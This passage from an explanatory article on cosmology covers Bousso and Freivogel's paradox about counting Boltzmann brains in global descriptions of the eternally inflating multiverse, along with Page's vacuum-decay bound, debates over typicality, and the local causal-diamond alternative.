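# Bousso and Freivogel's paradox in the global description of the multiverse

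## The multiverse, its infinities and observers made by chance

The paradox in the global description of the multiverse is an argument in cosmology about which observers to count in a theory of the universe. Raphael Bousso and Ben Freivogel, physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, presented it in October 2006 in a short paper, *A paradox in the global description of the multiverse*, which builds on an argument by the physicist Don Page. Cosmologists who think that our universe is one region of a much larger multiverse usually describe all of it at once, including places that no single observer could visit or receive signals from. Bousso and Freivogel argued that this approach leads to an absurd count of observers and that cosmologists should abandon it.

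### Vacua and bubbles

In physics, a vacuum is a stable or long-lived lowest-energy state of the laws of physics, with its own particles, constants and vacuum energy. Vacuum energy is the energy density of empty space, also called Einstein's cosmological constant. When space expands, matter thins out but vacuum energy does not, and positive vacuum energy makes the expansion accelerate. Astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of our universe is accelerating. A constant vacuum energy is the simplest explanation, though not the only one (Carroll 2017, *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*). If that explanation is right, vacuum energy already outweighs matter about three to one, and De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, expect it to dominate completely in another ten billion years or so. The universe would then be de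 Sitter space, which is nearly empty and expands exponentially at a fixed Hubble rate H. In our vacuum, distances would grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each Hubble time, 1/H, which is about 16 billion years.

Ours need not be the only vacuum. String theory appears to allow an enormous number of them, and Bousso and Freivogel work with the figure 10⁵⁰⁰. A vacuum can decay into another of lower energy when a microscopic region tunnels to the new state. The resulting bubble grows at nearly the speed of light, converting everything it meets. In an inflating vacuum, such bubbles usually fail to fill space because the space between them is growing too. This happens when the decay rate Γ is smaller than about H⁴, meaning that fewer than roughly one bubble forms per Hubble volume (a region about 1/H across, with the speed of light set to 1) per Hubble time. *Making predictions in the multiverse*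 (Freivogel, 2011) starts from this condition. Tunnelling rates tend to be exponentially small, so Freivogel thinks it extremely unlikely that no vacuum meets it.

In a toy model from Guth's *Eternal inflation and its implications* (2007), a stretch of inflating vacuum triples in length over some interval while a third of it decays into a "pocket universe". This leaves two inflating stretches, each as long as the original. After another interval there are four, then eight. The inflating share of the original stretch shrinks to (2/3)ⁿ after n intervals, but the amount of inflating space doubles every interval. This endless process, called eternal inflation, produces new pocket universes in batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

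The share shrinks while the amount grows because the share is a fraction of a comoving volume, a region whose boundary expands with space. Such a region follows the same matter over time, but its size in cubic light years can grow without limit.

Each bubble is also infinite inside. Suppose a swarm of clocks flies out from the point where the bubble formed, at every speed below that of light. Moving clocks run slow, so a clock that has travelled a very long way may still show an age of one second. If one ignores gravity, the events at which the clocks show the same age τ lie on the surface t² − r² = τ², where t and r are time and distance measured from the clocks' starting point. This surface has infinite volume. The bubble's inhabitants would naturally call it "space at age τ", since conditions are the same all over it. *Surviving the crash* (2008), a study of colliding bubbles, describes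 the interior as a complete open universe whose moments of equal age are hyperboloids. Someone outside sees a bubble of finite size at any given moment, because observers inside and outside disagree about which distant events are simultaneous.

*A Note on Infinities in Eternal Inflation* (2010) calls the sudden appearance of an infinite space "a truly remarkable claim", though it is the standard result. According to *Born in an Infinite Universe* (2010), collisions with other bubbles complicate a bubble's interior but do not remove its infinite connected region. Bousso and Freivogel add that if the new vacuum has positive energy, the bubble produces infinitely many daughter bubbles.

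### Dividing infinity by infinity

A theory with many vacua makes predictions by counting observations. If N(A) observations in the multiverse have result A and N(B) have result B, then A is N(A)/N(B) times as probable as B. In an eternally inflating multiverse both numbers are infinite, so the ratio is undefined without a rule for computing it.

Guth illustrates the difficulty with whole numbers. In the usual order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the odd numbers make up half the list, however far one extends it. The numbers can also be listed by repeatedly writing two odd numbers and then one even number, which gives 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6. Every whole number still appears exactly once, but two thirds of any long stretch are odd. Changing the order of counting has changed the ratio of even to odd from 1:1 to 1:2.

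Pocket universes have no natural order in time. None forms in the future of another, so which of two formed first depends on the observer's motion. A cosmologist can still choose a global time, count everything before some late cutoff and then let the cutoff go to infinity, but Guth reports that different choices of time give different answers. His toy model suggests why a later cutoff does not help. After n intervals it contains 2ⁿ − 1 universes, just over half of which formed in the latest interval. However late the cutoff, about half of the sample is close to it, and a small bend in the cutoff surface changes which universes are counted. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) also compares cutting off time to cutting off a list of integers.

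A measure is a rule for turning these infinite counts into finite relative probabilities. Cosmologists have not agreed on one, which is known as the measure problem. *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011) holds that, strictly speaking, inflation makes no testable predictions until someone solves the measure problem. De Simone and colleagues are less worried. They suggest proposing measures, working out what they imply, and rejecting those that conflict with observation. One of their tests concerns observers made by chance.

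### Why empty space makes things

De Sitter space has a horizon at a distance of about 1/H from each observer. The space in between grows so quickly that light from beyond the horizon never arrives. Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that the horizon of a black hole gives off heat, and he and Gary Gibbons soon found that the de Sitter horizon does the same. The full quantum state of the vacuum extends across the horizon, but each observer has access only to the near side, where the state has exactly the statistics of a thermal bath. Its temperature is H/2π in natural units, or ħH/2πk in ordinary ones, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and k is Boltzmann's constant. De Simone and colleagues give a temperature of 2.3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin for our vacuum, compared with 2.7 kelvin today for the radiation left over from the big bang.

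This temperature is low but not zero, and a thermal system occasionally enters an orderly state by chance. How often this happens depends on entropy, the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. A fluctuation that lowers entropy by ΔS has a probability proportional to exp(−ΔS), where exp(x) means e to the power x. Making an object of energy E in a bath at temperature T lowers the entropy by E/T. Carroll supposes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, about a gram of matter. That gives a ΔS of roughly 10⁶⁶ and a rate of exp(−10⁶⁶). At this level of precision, it makes no difference whether the rate is per second or per billion years.

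By the same formula, a galaxy of a trillion solar masses, or some 10⁴⁵ grams, requires an entropy decrease of about 10¹¹¹. The vacuum therefore makes gram-sized brains more often than such galaxies by a factor of about exp(10¹¹¹). A galaxy can house a great many observers, but far fewer than exp(10¹¹¹), so almost every observer the vacuum makes is about as small as an observer can be.

A small table in Albrecht (2014), *Tuning, Ergodicity, Equilibrium and Cosmology*, makes the same point without the exponentials. A system steps through 95 microscopic states in turn, and 74 of them look like equilibrium, which he labels level 1. The rest belong to four small excursions, which climb to level 3 and fall back, and one large excursion, which climbs to level 6. Level 3 occurs four times per cycle in the small excursions and twice in the large one, so the odds are two to one that a system found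 at level 3 is in a small excursion.

The number of fluctuated brains depends much more on how long the vacuum lasts than on what one counts as a brain. Carroll compares two imaginary universes, each the size of the region we can observe. Both contain between 10¹¹ and 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers, who evolved after a hot big bang, as we believe we did. One universe lasts 10¹⁸ seconds, roughly the present age of our universe, and its expected number of fluctuated brains is effectively zero. The other lasts exp(10¹²²) seconds and is expected to contain about exp(10¹²²) fluctuated brains, vastly more than even the highest estimate of ordinary observers.

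Carroll, with Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack, takes the minority view that no brains form in the de Sitter vacuum. They argue that its quantum state is stationary, so nothing in it changes with time. A particle detector there would register heat, but without a detector or anything else out of equilibrium, no event takes place. Carroll grants that this is controversial. The argument depends on what one thinks "happens" in a quantum state, and it may fail if de Sitter space has only a finite number of states, since a finite system never settles down completely. Bousso and Freivogel assume that the brains do form, as do De Simone and colleagues.

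### From Boltzmann to Boltzmann brains

The worry is older than modern cosmology. In the 1890s Ludwig Boltzmann defended his statistical account of heat against Ernst Zermelo, who objected that a closed mechanical system must eventually return close to its starting state, so its entropy cannot rise for ever. One of Boltzmann's replies, which he credited to his "old assistant, Dr. Schuetz", was that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and our world is a rare fluctuation out of it. The regions in equilibrium are dead, so they contain no observers.

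Arthur Eddington identified the flaw in 1931. If our world is a fluctuation that only has to contain observers, we should expect it to be as disordered as it can be while still containing them, but it is far more orderly than that. Richard Feynman later made the same point to first-year students at Caltech. If the order around us were a fluctuation, we should find disorder whenever we looked at a new part of the world, but we never do.

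Dyson, Kleban and Susskind updated the problem in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002). They treated the de Sitter space around one observer as a closed, warm box with an entropy of about 10¹²⁰. Left alone, such a box will return by chance to a state that starts a new round of inflation, after a time of order exp(10¹²⁰). But chance produces habitable worlds far more often in other ways. By their estimate, exp(10¹⁰⁰) microscopic states look like our universe today, and only exp(10¹⁰) of those could have grown from an inflationary beginning. The rest reached their present condition through a series of extremely unlikely events. Habitable worlds that differ from ours are even more common, such as one with the same chemical elements but a background radiation at 10 kelvin instead of 2.7. Dyson and colleagues concluded that perhaps our world has no true cosmological constant.

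Albrecht and Sorbo pointed out in *Can the universe afford inflation?* (2004) that, by this reasoning, the likeliest fluctuation consistent with everything you know is your own brain, with its memories of telescope pictures, forming out of chaos and promptly dissolving again. They headed the passage "Boltzmann's Brain". Albrecht's later paper traces the name to the 2004 paper, although there they wrote only that the paradox is "sometimes called" that and referred readers to a 1986 book by John Barrow and Frank Tipler. In current usage, a Boltzmann brain is any observer produced by a rare thermal or quantum fluctuation in nearly empty space. Carroll adds that it would most likely form slowly, in the reverse of the way it would decay, and that its memories would have no connection with any past event.

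Albrecht had hoped that inflation would solve the problem. In *Cosmic Inflation and the Arrow of Time* (2002), he argued that a small fluctuation in the field that drives inflation can grow into a vast, orderly universe containing many observers with real histories. This helps explain how ordinary observers arise, but it doesn't prevent fluctuations in the de Sitter space that their universe leaves behind, which continue long after the last star has burnt out.

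### Typical observers, and two pictures of the multiverse

All of this is consistent with observation unless we add a further premise. Guth remarks that in an eternally inflating universe, anything that can happen will happen, and infinitely often. The fact that somebody sees an orderly sky therefore rules out almost nothing. To get predictions, cosmologists use the typicality assumption that we should reason as if we were randomly drawn from all the observers in our situation. *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* (2015) treats it simply as a rule for extracting predictions from a theory, and Freivogel identifies it with the principle of indifference. It has had one notable success. Steven Weinberg assumed that our vacuum energy would be typical of the regions that contain observers, and on that basis correctly predicted that astronomers would soon detect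 it. Cosmologists dispute whether the rule still holds when most of the observers it draws from are Boltzmann brains.

In the global picture, the draw is made from the whole multiverse, with its infinitely many bubbles, each infinite and most of them forever out of reach of one another. The local picture includes only what is causally accessible from one worldline, the path of a single observer through space and time. Bousso and Freivogel define this region as a causal diamond, which consists of everything that an early event on the worldline can influence and that can in turn influence a late one. In our vacuum, the diamond is roughly the interior of the de Sitter horizon, a region of finite size. Any experiment that anyone can perform fits inside some such diamond, so the local picture loses nothing testable. Defenders of the global picture can reply that space continues beyond what one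 person can see. Bousso and Freivogel called the global picture's infinities "figments of our imagination", but they accepted that the local picture's simplicity alone would not persuade everyone to drop the global one, and that a sharp contradiction had not yet been found.

Bousso and Freivogel's paradox concerns Boltzmann brains, which are observers formed by chance fluctuations. In the global description, a comoving volume contains a finite number of ordinary observers, but the number of Boltzmann brains in it grows without limit as long as its vacuum keeps inflating. A typical observer should therefore be a Boltzmann brain in empty space, which conflicts with the sky full of galaxies that we see.

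## Why a global count makes almost every observer a fluctuation

Bousso and Freivogel's argument rests on six premises:

1. Empty de Sitter space produces observers by chance at some rate, however small.
2. A comoving volume contains a finite number of ordinary observers, because they depend on stars and stars burn out.
3. If a vacuum inflates eternally, the undecayed part of a comoving volume grows without limit, so infinitely many Boltzmann brains form in it.
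4. At least one vacuum that can contain observers inflates eternally.
5. The right way to compare kinds of observer across the multiverse is to count them per comoving volume.
6. We should reason as if we were a random draw from all the observers counted.

Together the six conflict with what we see, so at least one must be false. Physicists still disagree about which.

### Page's argument about our own vacuum

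The core of the argument comes from Page's *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* (2006), which appeared earlier the same month. Page asked only whether most observers in our own vacuum are ordinary, so he didn't have to compare different vacua. If space is infinite, there are infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many fluctuations, so he compared their numbers in a comoving volume. This method gives the right answer for any finite universe, however large, and he assumed it also works for an infinite one.

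If the universe ended on a fixed date, that date could be very remote. Page had earlier put the limit at about 10⁶⁰ years for a universe that expands exponentially. But a vacuum decays through bubbles that form at random places and times, so parts of it survive much longer than average and keep expanding. The number of Boltzmann brains therefore stays finite only if bubbles form fast enough.

Let A be the number of bubbles that form per unit of spacetime volume. Bubble walls move at nearly the speed of light, so a point survives only if no bubble has formed in its past light cone, the region from which light could have reached it. If that region has spacetime volume V₄, the chance of survival is exp(−AV₄). In de Sitter space the expansion keeps the cone's radius below 1/H, however far back one traces it. At late times, each further unit of time therefore adds a sphere's worth of volume, 4π/3H³,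 and the surviving fraction of a comoving volume falls as exp(−4πAt/3H³). Meanwhile the comoving volume itself grows as exp(3Ht), since each of its three dimensions grows as exp(Ht). The undecayed volume is the product of the two:

exp[(3H − 4πA/3H³)t]

Its total over all time is finite only if the exponent is negative, which requires

A > 9H⁴/4π.

In the units that De Simone and colleagues use, the vacuum inflates eternally if fewer than three bubbles form per Hubble volume per Hubble time. This bound does not depend on how fast Boltzmann brains form, because any positive rate produces infinitely many of them in an infinite spacetime volume.

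For our vacuum, Page found that the slowest permitted decay is about one bubble every 18 billion years in a cube of space 18 billion light years across. Allowing for the uncertainties in the astronomical data, he concluded that the universe has a half-life of less than 19 billion years from now, and that the chance of it decaying before the present was at least 4%. With nearly seven billion people alive, the expected number of deaths was at least seven per century, though in any actual century decay would kill either no one or, without warning, everyone.

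Page had several doubts about this conclusion. The decay rate also has an upper limit, which he put at about a thousand times the lower one, because observers as late as us would be surprising in a vacuum that decayed any faster. Decay rates depend exponentially on the underlying physics, so a thousandfold range in the rate allows only a narrow range in the physical parameters. In one proposed mechanism, the rate depends on the mass of the gravitino, a hypothetical particle, and that mass would have to lie within a range only 0.6% wide. The need for observers can explain the upper limit but not the lower one, since ordinary observers could live in a vacuum that lasts for ever. In *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe* (2009), Page reported that decay through the Higgs field would also require a narrow range, with the Higgs mass inside a window of 0.1 GeV.

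Page also considered ways out. The universe's acceleration might come from a slowly weakening field instead of a constant vacuum energy, although this would need its own fine-tuning. Or the comoving volume might, after an immense time, tunnel back into inflation and produce infinitely many ordinary observers too. Page proposed to stop counting before that became likely, and admitted that this was ad hoc. This is a gap in the argument, because the claim that ordinary observers are finite in number depends on excluding new big bangs inside the volume.

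### From one vacuum to all of them

Even if our own vacuum decays rapidly, infinitely many brains form in each comoving volume of any other vacuum that decays slowly and can contain observers. These brains could vastly outnumber the ordinary observers in our vacuum, since each comoving volume of it contains only finitely many. Page considered this only a worrying possibility, because he knew of no reliable way to compare volumes in disconnected parts of the multiverse. Bousso and Freivogel made it the centre of their paper. They compared the volumes using the pocket-based measure, which they considered the best global measure available. Garriga, Schwartz-Perlov, Vilenkin and Winitzki had proposed it in 2005.

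The pocket-based measure assigns each type of vacuum a probability

P = p × f,

where p is the relative abundance of bubbles of that type and f is the number of observers per unit comoving volume inside one. To choose the same unit in every bubble, the measure relies on the fact that very young bubbles all have the same open geometry. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, later objected that this is true only if one ignores both the thickness of the bubble wall and collisions with other bubbles, and that the two approximations cannot both be good.

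Suppose there are only two types of bubble. Of every million bubbles, 999,999 contain a vacuum that decays quickly and has ten observers per unit of comoving volume, all of them ordinary. The remaining one contains a vacuum that inflates eternally. Its p is one in a million, but its f is infinite, since by Page's argument brains keep forming in an ever larger volume. The product of p and f is therefore infinite, and the common vacuum gets a probability of zero. In the rare vacuum, Boltzmann brains infinitely outnumber ordinary observers. The same result follows if any eternally inflating vacuum with a horizon large enough to hold one observer has a p above zero.

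Bousso and Freivogel concluded that either the string landscape contains no such vacuum or the pocket-based measure is wrong. They thought the first option very unlikely. In a toy landscape that Bousso had built with Joseph Polchinski, our vacuum has a lifetime of about exp(10¹⁰). That model has roughly a hundred fluxes, which are fields wound around the extra dimensions of string theory. Adding fluxes shortens the lifetime, but the upper exponent would have to fall from 10 to about 3 for the lifetime to be ten billion years. No realistic number of fluxes would shorten it that much in a landscape that also explains why our vacuum energy is so small.

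Bousso and Freivogel traced the paradox to the extra weight that global counts give to worldlines that avoid decay. In a vacuum where one bubble forms per Hubble volume per Hubble time, only about one worldline in 10⁴³ remains after 100 Hubble times. But space around the survivors has grown in volume by a factor of e³⁰⁰, so there is about 10⁸⁷ times as much undecayed vacuum as at the start. Most of the volume in the global picture therefore surrounds the least likely worldlines, those that avoided decay for an extraordinarily long time. Bousso and Freivogel found it unsurprising that most observers there should have equally unlikely origins. They preferred to count only what one observer can reach, because this growth in volume doesn't affect that count.

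Bousso and Freivogel proved less than the title of their paper suggests. They showed that the pocket-based measure, as first formulated, fails if an eternally inflating vacuum with room for observers exists. They "suspect" that every global measure fails in the same way, but said they could not prove it. Their diagnosis makes the suspicion reasonable, but a global measure doesn't have to follow each comoving volume into the infinite future before moving on to the next. By December, Andrei Linde and Vilenkin had each proposed a different global count. Vilenkin's repaired the pocket-based measure so that f excludes Boltzmann brains. In *Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?* (2006), Page called his own use of comoving volumes an "untested ansatz". He conceded that it fits observation worse than the alternatives unless the universe is about to decay, though he found the alternatives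 less natural.

### Are we a random draw?

Suppose we think it equally likely that Jupiter's atmosphere contains a trillion intelligent beings or none. If we are a random draw from the intelligent beings in the solar system, then being human is good evidence against the Jovians, because if they existed we would almost certainly have been Jovian. The probability that they exist falls from one half to less than 1%, without any observation of Jupiter. The example comes from *Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki, 2007), and the numbers come from Carroll.

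Hartle and Srednicki use the term "selection fallacy" for reasoning as though we had been picked at random from a group, and they mention Bousso and Freivogel's paper among those that argue this way. Intelligent beings on Earth noticed that they existed and called themselves humans, and they would have done so whatever was happening on Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki point out that if "I am human" were the result of a random draw, two human authors would have to count as two draws, which is plainly wrong.

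In their view, we can infer from our data only that our situation occurs at least once. They imagine a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue. In one theory every cycle is red, in another only a few are, and we see red. If each red cycle contains observers with probability q, the probability of at least one observation of red in a theory with N red cycles is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. When N is large, this is close to 1 even if nearly all the cycles are blue, so seeing red doesn't favour either theory. By the same reasoning, a multiverse full of Boltzmann brains is consistent with what we see as long as it also contains us.

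Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, agreed that nobody selected us but thought we should calculate as though somebody had. Suppose a theory predicts one region where observers see result D₁ and 999 where they see D₂. Both results certainly exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to 2. But each observer sees only one, so the probabilities of what an observer sees must add up to 1. If nothing else distinguishes the regions, those probabilities are 0.001 and 0.999. Page compared this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome occurs but physicists still calculate as if only one did. Without such a rule, he argued, the best theory would be that everything exists, since it predicts every possible observation with certainty.

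Bousso and colleagues illustrated the point with a laboratory experiment. Suppose that, according to a theory, an electron has a one-in-a-million probability of being measured as "spin up". If we measure it and get spin up, we reject the theory. Under Hartle and Srednicki's rule, however, we must ask how likely it is that some laboratory somewhere gets this result. If a billion laboratories do the experiment, that probability is practically 1, so we would not reject the theory. We could never reject a theory without knowing how many laboratories the universe contains, and building a second laboratory would make the results of the first less conclusive.

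This is a strong objection to dropping the random draw altogether, but it leaves open which observers to draw from. The Jovians are a problem only because the draw includes beings we already know we are not. Carroll avoids this by adopting a rule from Radford Neal, under which you treat yourself as a random draw only from observers who share everything you know, including your memories and what you see around you. This rule excludes Jovians but not Boltzmann brains, because a vacuum that lasts long enough produces vast numbers of brains with exactly your memories. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) concludes more generally that the choice of group makes no substantive difference, provided the group is large enough for the question.

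De Simone and colleagues consider an observer trying to predict what she will see next. They treat her brain and its fluctuated copies as computers running the same program on the same data. She cannot tell which of these computers she is, so she should give each one equal weight. Nearly all of them are brains in empty space, which are about to see something incoherent or nothing at all. The theory therefore implies that her next experience will make no sense, but the world stays orderly.

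Carroll doubts that the continued order is evidence that we are not fluctuations. You might look through a radio telescope, look again a second later, and find the background radiation still there. But in a universe dominated by fluctuations, most observers who remember doing this are fluctuations too, and their memory of the first look is false. Carroll rejects theories that predict such a universe because they are "cognitively unstable", a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. If such a theory is true, our knowledge of physics almost certainly fluctuated into our heads, and we have no reason to trust the reasoning that led us to the theory. The theory could still be true, but nobody could have good grounds for believing it, so Carroll gives it a prior probability of about zero.

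Hartle and Srednicki later offered a way to keep these theories by adding a "xerographic distribution" to each one. This distribution states how likely we are to be each of the observers in the theory, and it could give all the weight to ordinary observers. Carroll considers that cheating, since it relies on a fact no observer can check. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, accepts that the theories are cognitively unstable but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them.

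The cognitive instability argument helps Bousso and Freivogel because it only requires us to be typical of observers who share our data. But they still face the measure problem. An infinite multiverse contains infinitely many Boltzmann brains and infinitely many ordinary observers with our data, so they need a measure to say that the brains outnumber the ordinary observers. The contradiction with observation also counts against the measure and the typicality assumption jointly. Hartle's *Essays* (2018) make that point about cosmological theories in general. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) adds that we can neither assume that we are typical nor ignore the question, because a theory's predictions depend on the answer.

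Some researchers have recently denied that counting observers matters. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that without some built-in preference among hypotheses, we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains even in a universe that contains none. If observers favor patterns that a short computer program can generate, they expect an orderly future even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. The number of brains in a cosmological model would then be no reason to reject it. Markus Müller defends a more radical version in a debate with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, *Realism about the external world* (2026). On Müller's view, you are an abstract pattern with no location in any physical world, so you cannot ask which copy you are. The chance of each next experience depends on how simply it continues the pattern so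 far. This would remove the paradox, but only by making the physical world a by-product of such patterns, which McQueen does not accept.

Cosmologists still count observers. For example, *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) limits how long each cycle of its model can last by requiring ordinary observers to outnumber Boltzmann brains.

### Does empty space really make observers?

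Boddy, Carroll and Pollack's *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014) disputes the first step of the paradox. It argues that the word "fluctuation" covers several different things. The electron in an undisturbed atom has no definite position, so repeated measurements give scattered results, but its state doesn't change between measurements. The molecules in a box of gas, by contrast, keep rearranging even while the gas looks the same from outside, and given enough time they could form a brain. The question is whether empty de Sitter space is like the atom or the gas.

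Boddy and colleagues say that the vacuum is like the atom, because nothing in it could record a fluctuation. A recording device has to start in an orderly "ready" state, and even a detector left in the vacuum would eventually settle into equilibrium. Our universe has not reached the vacuum state, but each horizon-sized patch is approaching it, and they calculate that only a small, finite number of brains could form in a patch on the way.

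The exception is a patch with a finite number of quantum states, where brains would still form. The number would be finite if the interior of one horizon were a complete description of the universe and every vacuum had positive energy. If the landscape also includes a vacuum of exactly zero energy, the number of states is infinite and the patch can become quiet. Carroll finds such a vacuum quite plausible in string theory, where Bousso and Freivogel's paradox is set. But the same reasoning rules out tunnelling from a quiet vacuum up to one of higher energy and makes some forms of eternal inflation much rarer, so escaping the paradox this way also requires revising the picture of the multiverse in which it arises.

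Carroll discusses two replies. Seth Lloyd holds that an event happens if it belongs to a set of possible histories that do not interfere with one another. Even an unchanging quantum state allows sets of histories in which many things happen, including the formation of brains. Carroll answers that by this standard, brains would form in almost any cosmology, even in flat empty space at zero temperature. Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel point out that a patch might look unchanging from inside but be linked to records elsewhere so that real observers exist in it. Carroll doubts that cosmic evolution produces such states, but he thinks both replies deserve more work.

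*Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) criticises the simple argument that we are probably isolated brains because the universe has more possible states with isolated brains than with brains on planets. It argues that, once gravity is taken into account, brains are much more likely to be found in star systems than in fluctuations of a smooth early universe. This objection barely weakens Page's argument, which requires only that brains form at a positive rate in an unlimited volume.

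*Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (2026) describes a system with the finite entropy of de Sitter space that never returns to its earlier states, because many of its properties keep changing at random. If our universe is like that, finite entropy doesn't by itself imply that the past will recur. But as Carroll notes, a Boltzmann brain requires only a local fluctuation, not the return of the whole system to an earlier state.

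## Counting only what one observer can reach

Bousso and Freivogel accepted that empty space makes observers, but counted only those inside one causal diamond. Any observer's diamond will do.

### The lesson from black holes

The idea comes from a puzzle about black holes. Suppose a star collapses into a black hole, which then slowly evaporates by giving off Hawking radiation. Physicists have considerable evidence that, for someone who stays outside, this process destroys no information. The radiation must therefore carry away the star's full quantum state. But at one moment the collapsing star is inside the hole and the radiation is outside, both in places where space is so nearly flat that ordinary physics should hold. There are then two copies of the same quantum state, which quantum mechanics does not allow.

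In the early 1990s Leonard Susskind and others pointed out that no observer could ever see this happen. An observer who stays outside the black hole sees only the radiation, and one who falls in sees only the star. The contradiction arises only in a description that covers both the inside and the outside, so they gave up that description.

Bousso and Freivogel saw no reason why this lesson should apply only to black holes, since an observer in de Sitter space also has a horizon. In *Eternal inflation*, Bousso, Freivogel and Yang make the connection more precise with a thought experiment. An apparatus falls into a large black hole and measures the spin of an electron after crossing the horizon. It then moves a neutron star to one of two places, depending on the result. Anyone inside finds the star in one place, but an observer outside never learns the result, so her description of the interior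 contains both possibilities in superposition. Because a neutron star is heavy enough to bend space noticeably, she cannot assign the interior a single shape.

In eternal inflation, bubbles form at random beyond every observer's horizon, and each one changes the shape of space on very large scales. As a result, no observer can work out a definite geometry for the whole multiverse, even if she knows exactly how it began. Cosmologists disagree about how to slice the multiverse into moments of time, but on this view there is no definite geometry to slice.

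The analogy is weaker than it looks. The black-hole puzzle contradicts a basic law of quantum mechanics and requires no assumption about typical observers. The cosmological paradox contradicts only what we see, and only if we are typical and comoving volume is the right unit for counting. Restricting the description to one observer removes the black-hole puzzle completely, but a single causal diamond can still fill up with Boltzmann brains if its vacuum lasts long enough. Even if an observer can't assign a definite shape to the region beyond her horizon, it doesn't follow that observers there should be left out of the count.

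The local picture removes a second problem with global counts, which Feldstein, Hall and Watari found in 2005. If a vacuum's probability grows with its volume, one where early inflation multiplied distances by e a billion times is about exp(10⁹) times as likely as one where it did so 60 times. In typical families of models, the duration of inflation rises or falls steadily with the strength of the density variations from which galaxies grow. We should therefore see either the strongest or the weakest variations that observers can tolerate, but the observed strength, about one part in 100,000, is in the middle of the tolerable range. The local count has no such bias because extra inflation doesn't enlarge the causal diamond at late times.

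### Decay only has to beat the first brain

In our vacuum the de Sitter horizon has a fixed radius R of about 16 billion light years. A single bubble that forms inside it soon replaces everything there, whereas bubbles in a comoving volume may never fill that volume, because it expands with space.

Suppose that one bubble forms per Hubble volume every thousand Hubble times. By Page's argument, a comoving volume then produces an unlimited number of brains. But a single worldline stays in this vacuum for only about a thousand Hubble times, and the region around it doesn't grow. The expected number of brains in that region is the vacuum's average lifetime divided by the average wait for one brain. To keep that number below one, the vacuum only has to decay, on average, before a brain would form.

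Bousso and Freivogel estimate the wait as

t ~ exp(ER),

where E is the brain's energy and R is the horizon radius, in units that set the speed of light and Planck's constant to 1. Apart from a factor of 2π, ER is the brain's energy divided by the temperature of the vacuum. A brain of 1 kg has an energy of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. At the temperature that De Simone and colleagues give for our vacuum, the thermal energy kT is about 3 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Dividing one by the other gives an exponent of about 3 × 10⁶⁹. Our vacuum may therefore last for up to exp(3 × 10⁶⁹) Hubble times, whereas Page's limit was little more than one.

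The unit of time still makes no practical difference, since converting Hubble times into seconds adds only 41 to a 70-digit exponent. The expected number of brains is the vacuum's lifetime divided by the time a brain takes to form, and dividing subtracts the exponents. If the vacuum lasts exp(10⁷⁰) Hubble times and a brain takes exp(10⁶⁹), the expected number is exp(9 × 10⁶⁹).

*Evidence for a bound on the lifetime of de Sitter space*, by Freivogel and Lippert (2008), applies this arithmetic to whole planets. Our vacuum could last at most its recurrence time, about exp(10¹²³) Hubble times, after which a closed system returns close to its starting state. They estimate that an Earth forms by chance every exp(10⁹²) Hubble times. (The formula above puts the exponent nearer 10⁹⁴, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) About exp(10¹²³ − 10⁹²) such Earths would then form within the recurrence time,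 which is still roughly exp(10¹²³) because 10⁹² is negligible compared with 10¹²³. The region inside our horizon contains only about 10²² ordinary Earths, or exp(51). A vacuum that lasted for its recurrence time would therefore fail even the local test, by a factor of about exp(10¹²³).

The test applies to every vacuum that can host a Boltzmann brain. A vacuum with more energy has a smaller horizon and a higher temperature, so it makes brains sooner. Bousso and Freivogel take the extreme case of a 100 kg observer who just fits inside a horizon of 1 metre, for which the wait is about exp(10⁴⁵). De Simone and colleagues point out that a human brain would not work there. If the horizon is smaller than about 10⁸ metres, the expansion of space pulls the two ends of a brain apart more strongly than the Earth's gravity pulls on us. At 10⁸ metres, the wait for a 1 kg brain is about exp(10⁵¹).

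A single vacuum could be enough to make brains outnumber ordinary observers. Suppose one of the landscape's 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua produced exp(10⁵⁰) brains per visit, and a worldline had one chance in 10⁵⁰⁰ of entering it. Since 10⁵⁰⁰ is only about exp(1,151), the expected number of brains would still be vastly larger than the number of ordinary observers.

A vacuum with exactly zero energy seems to pose another problem, since its causal diamond can grow without limit. Bousso and Freivogel reply that such a vacuum must be supersymmetric (every type of particle has a partner of equal mass) and that observers cannot exist in it.

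### A probability for each vacuum

The local picture also needs a rule for assigning a probability to each vacuum. Bousso had proposed one in May 2006, five months before the paradox, in *Holographic probabilities in eternal inflation*. The rule follows one worldline as it passes from vacuum to vacuum and counts the average number of times it enters each type. Dividing each count by the total gives the probability of that vacuum, which is then multiplied by a weight for the observers who arise there.

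His example has three vacua. A always decays to B. B usually decays to Z, a terminal vacuum from which nothing returns, but with probability ε, set here to 0.01, it jumps back up to A.

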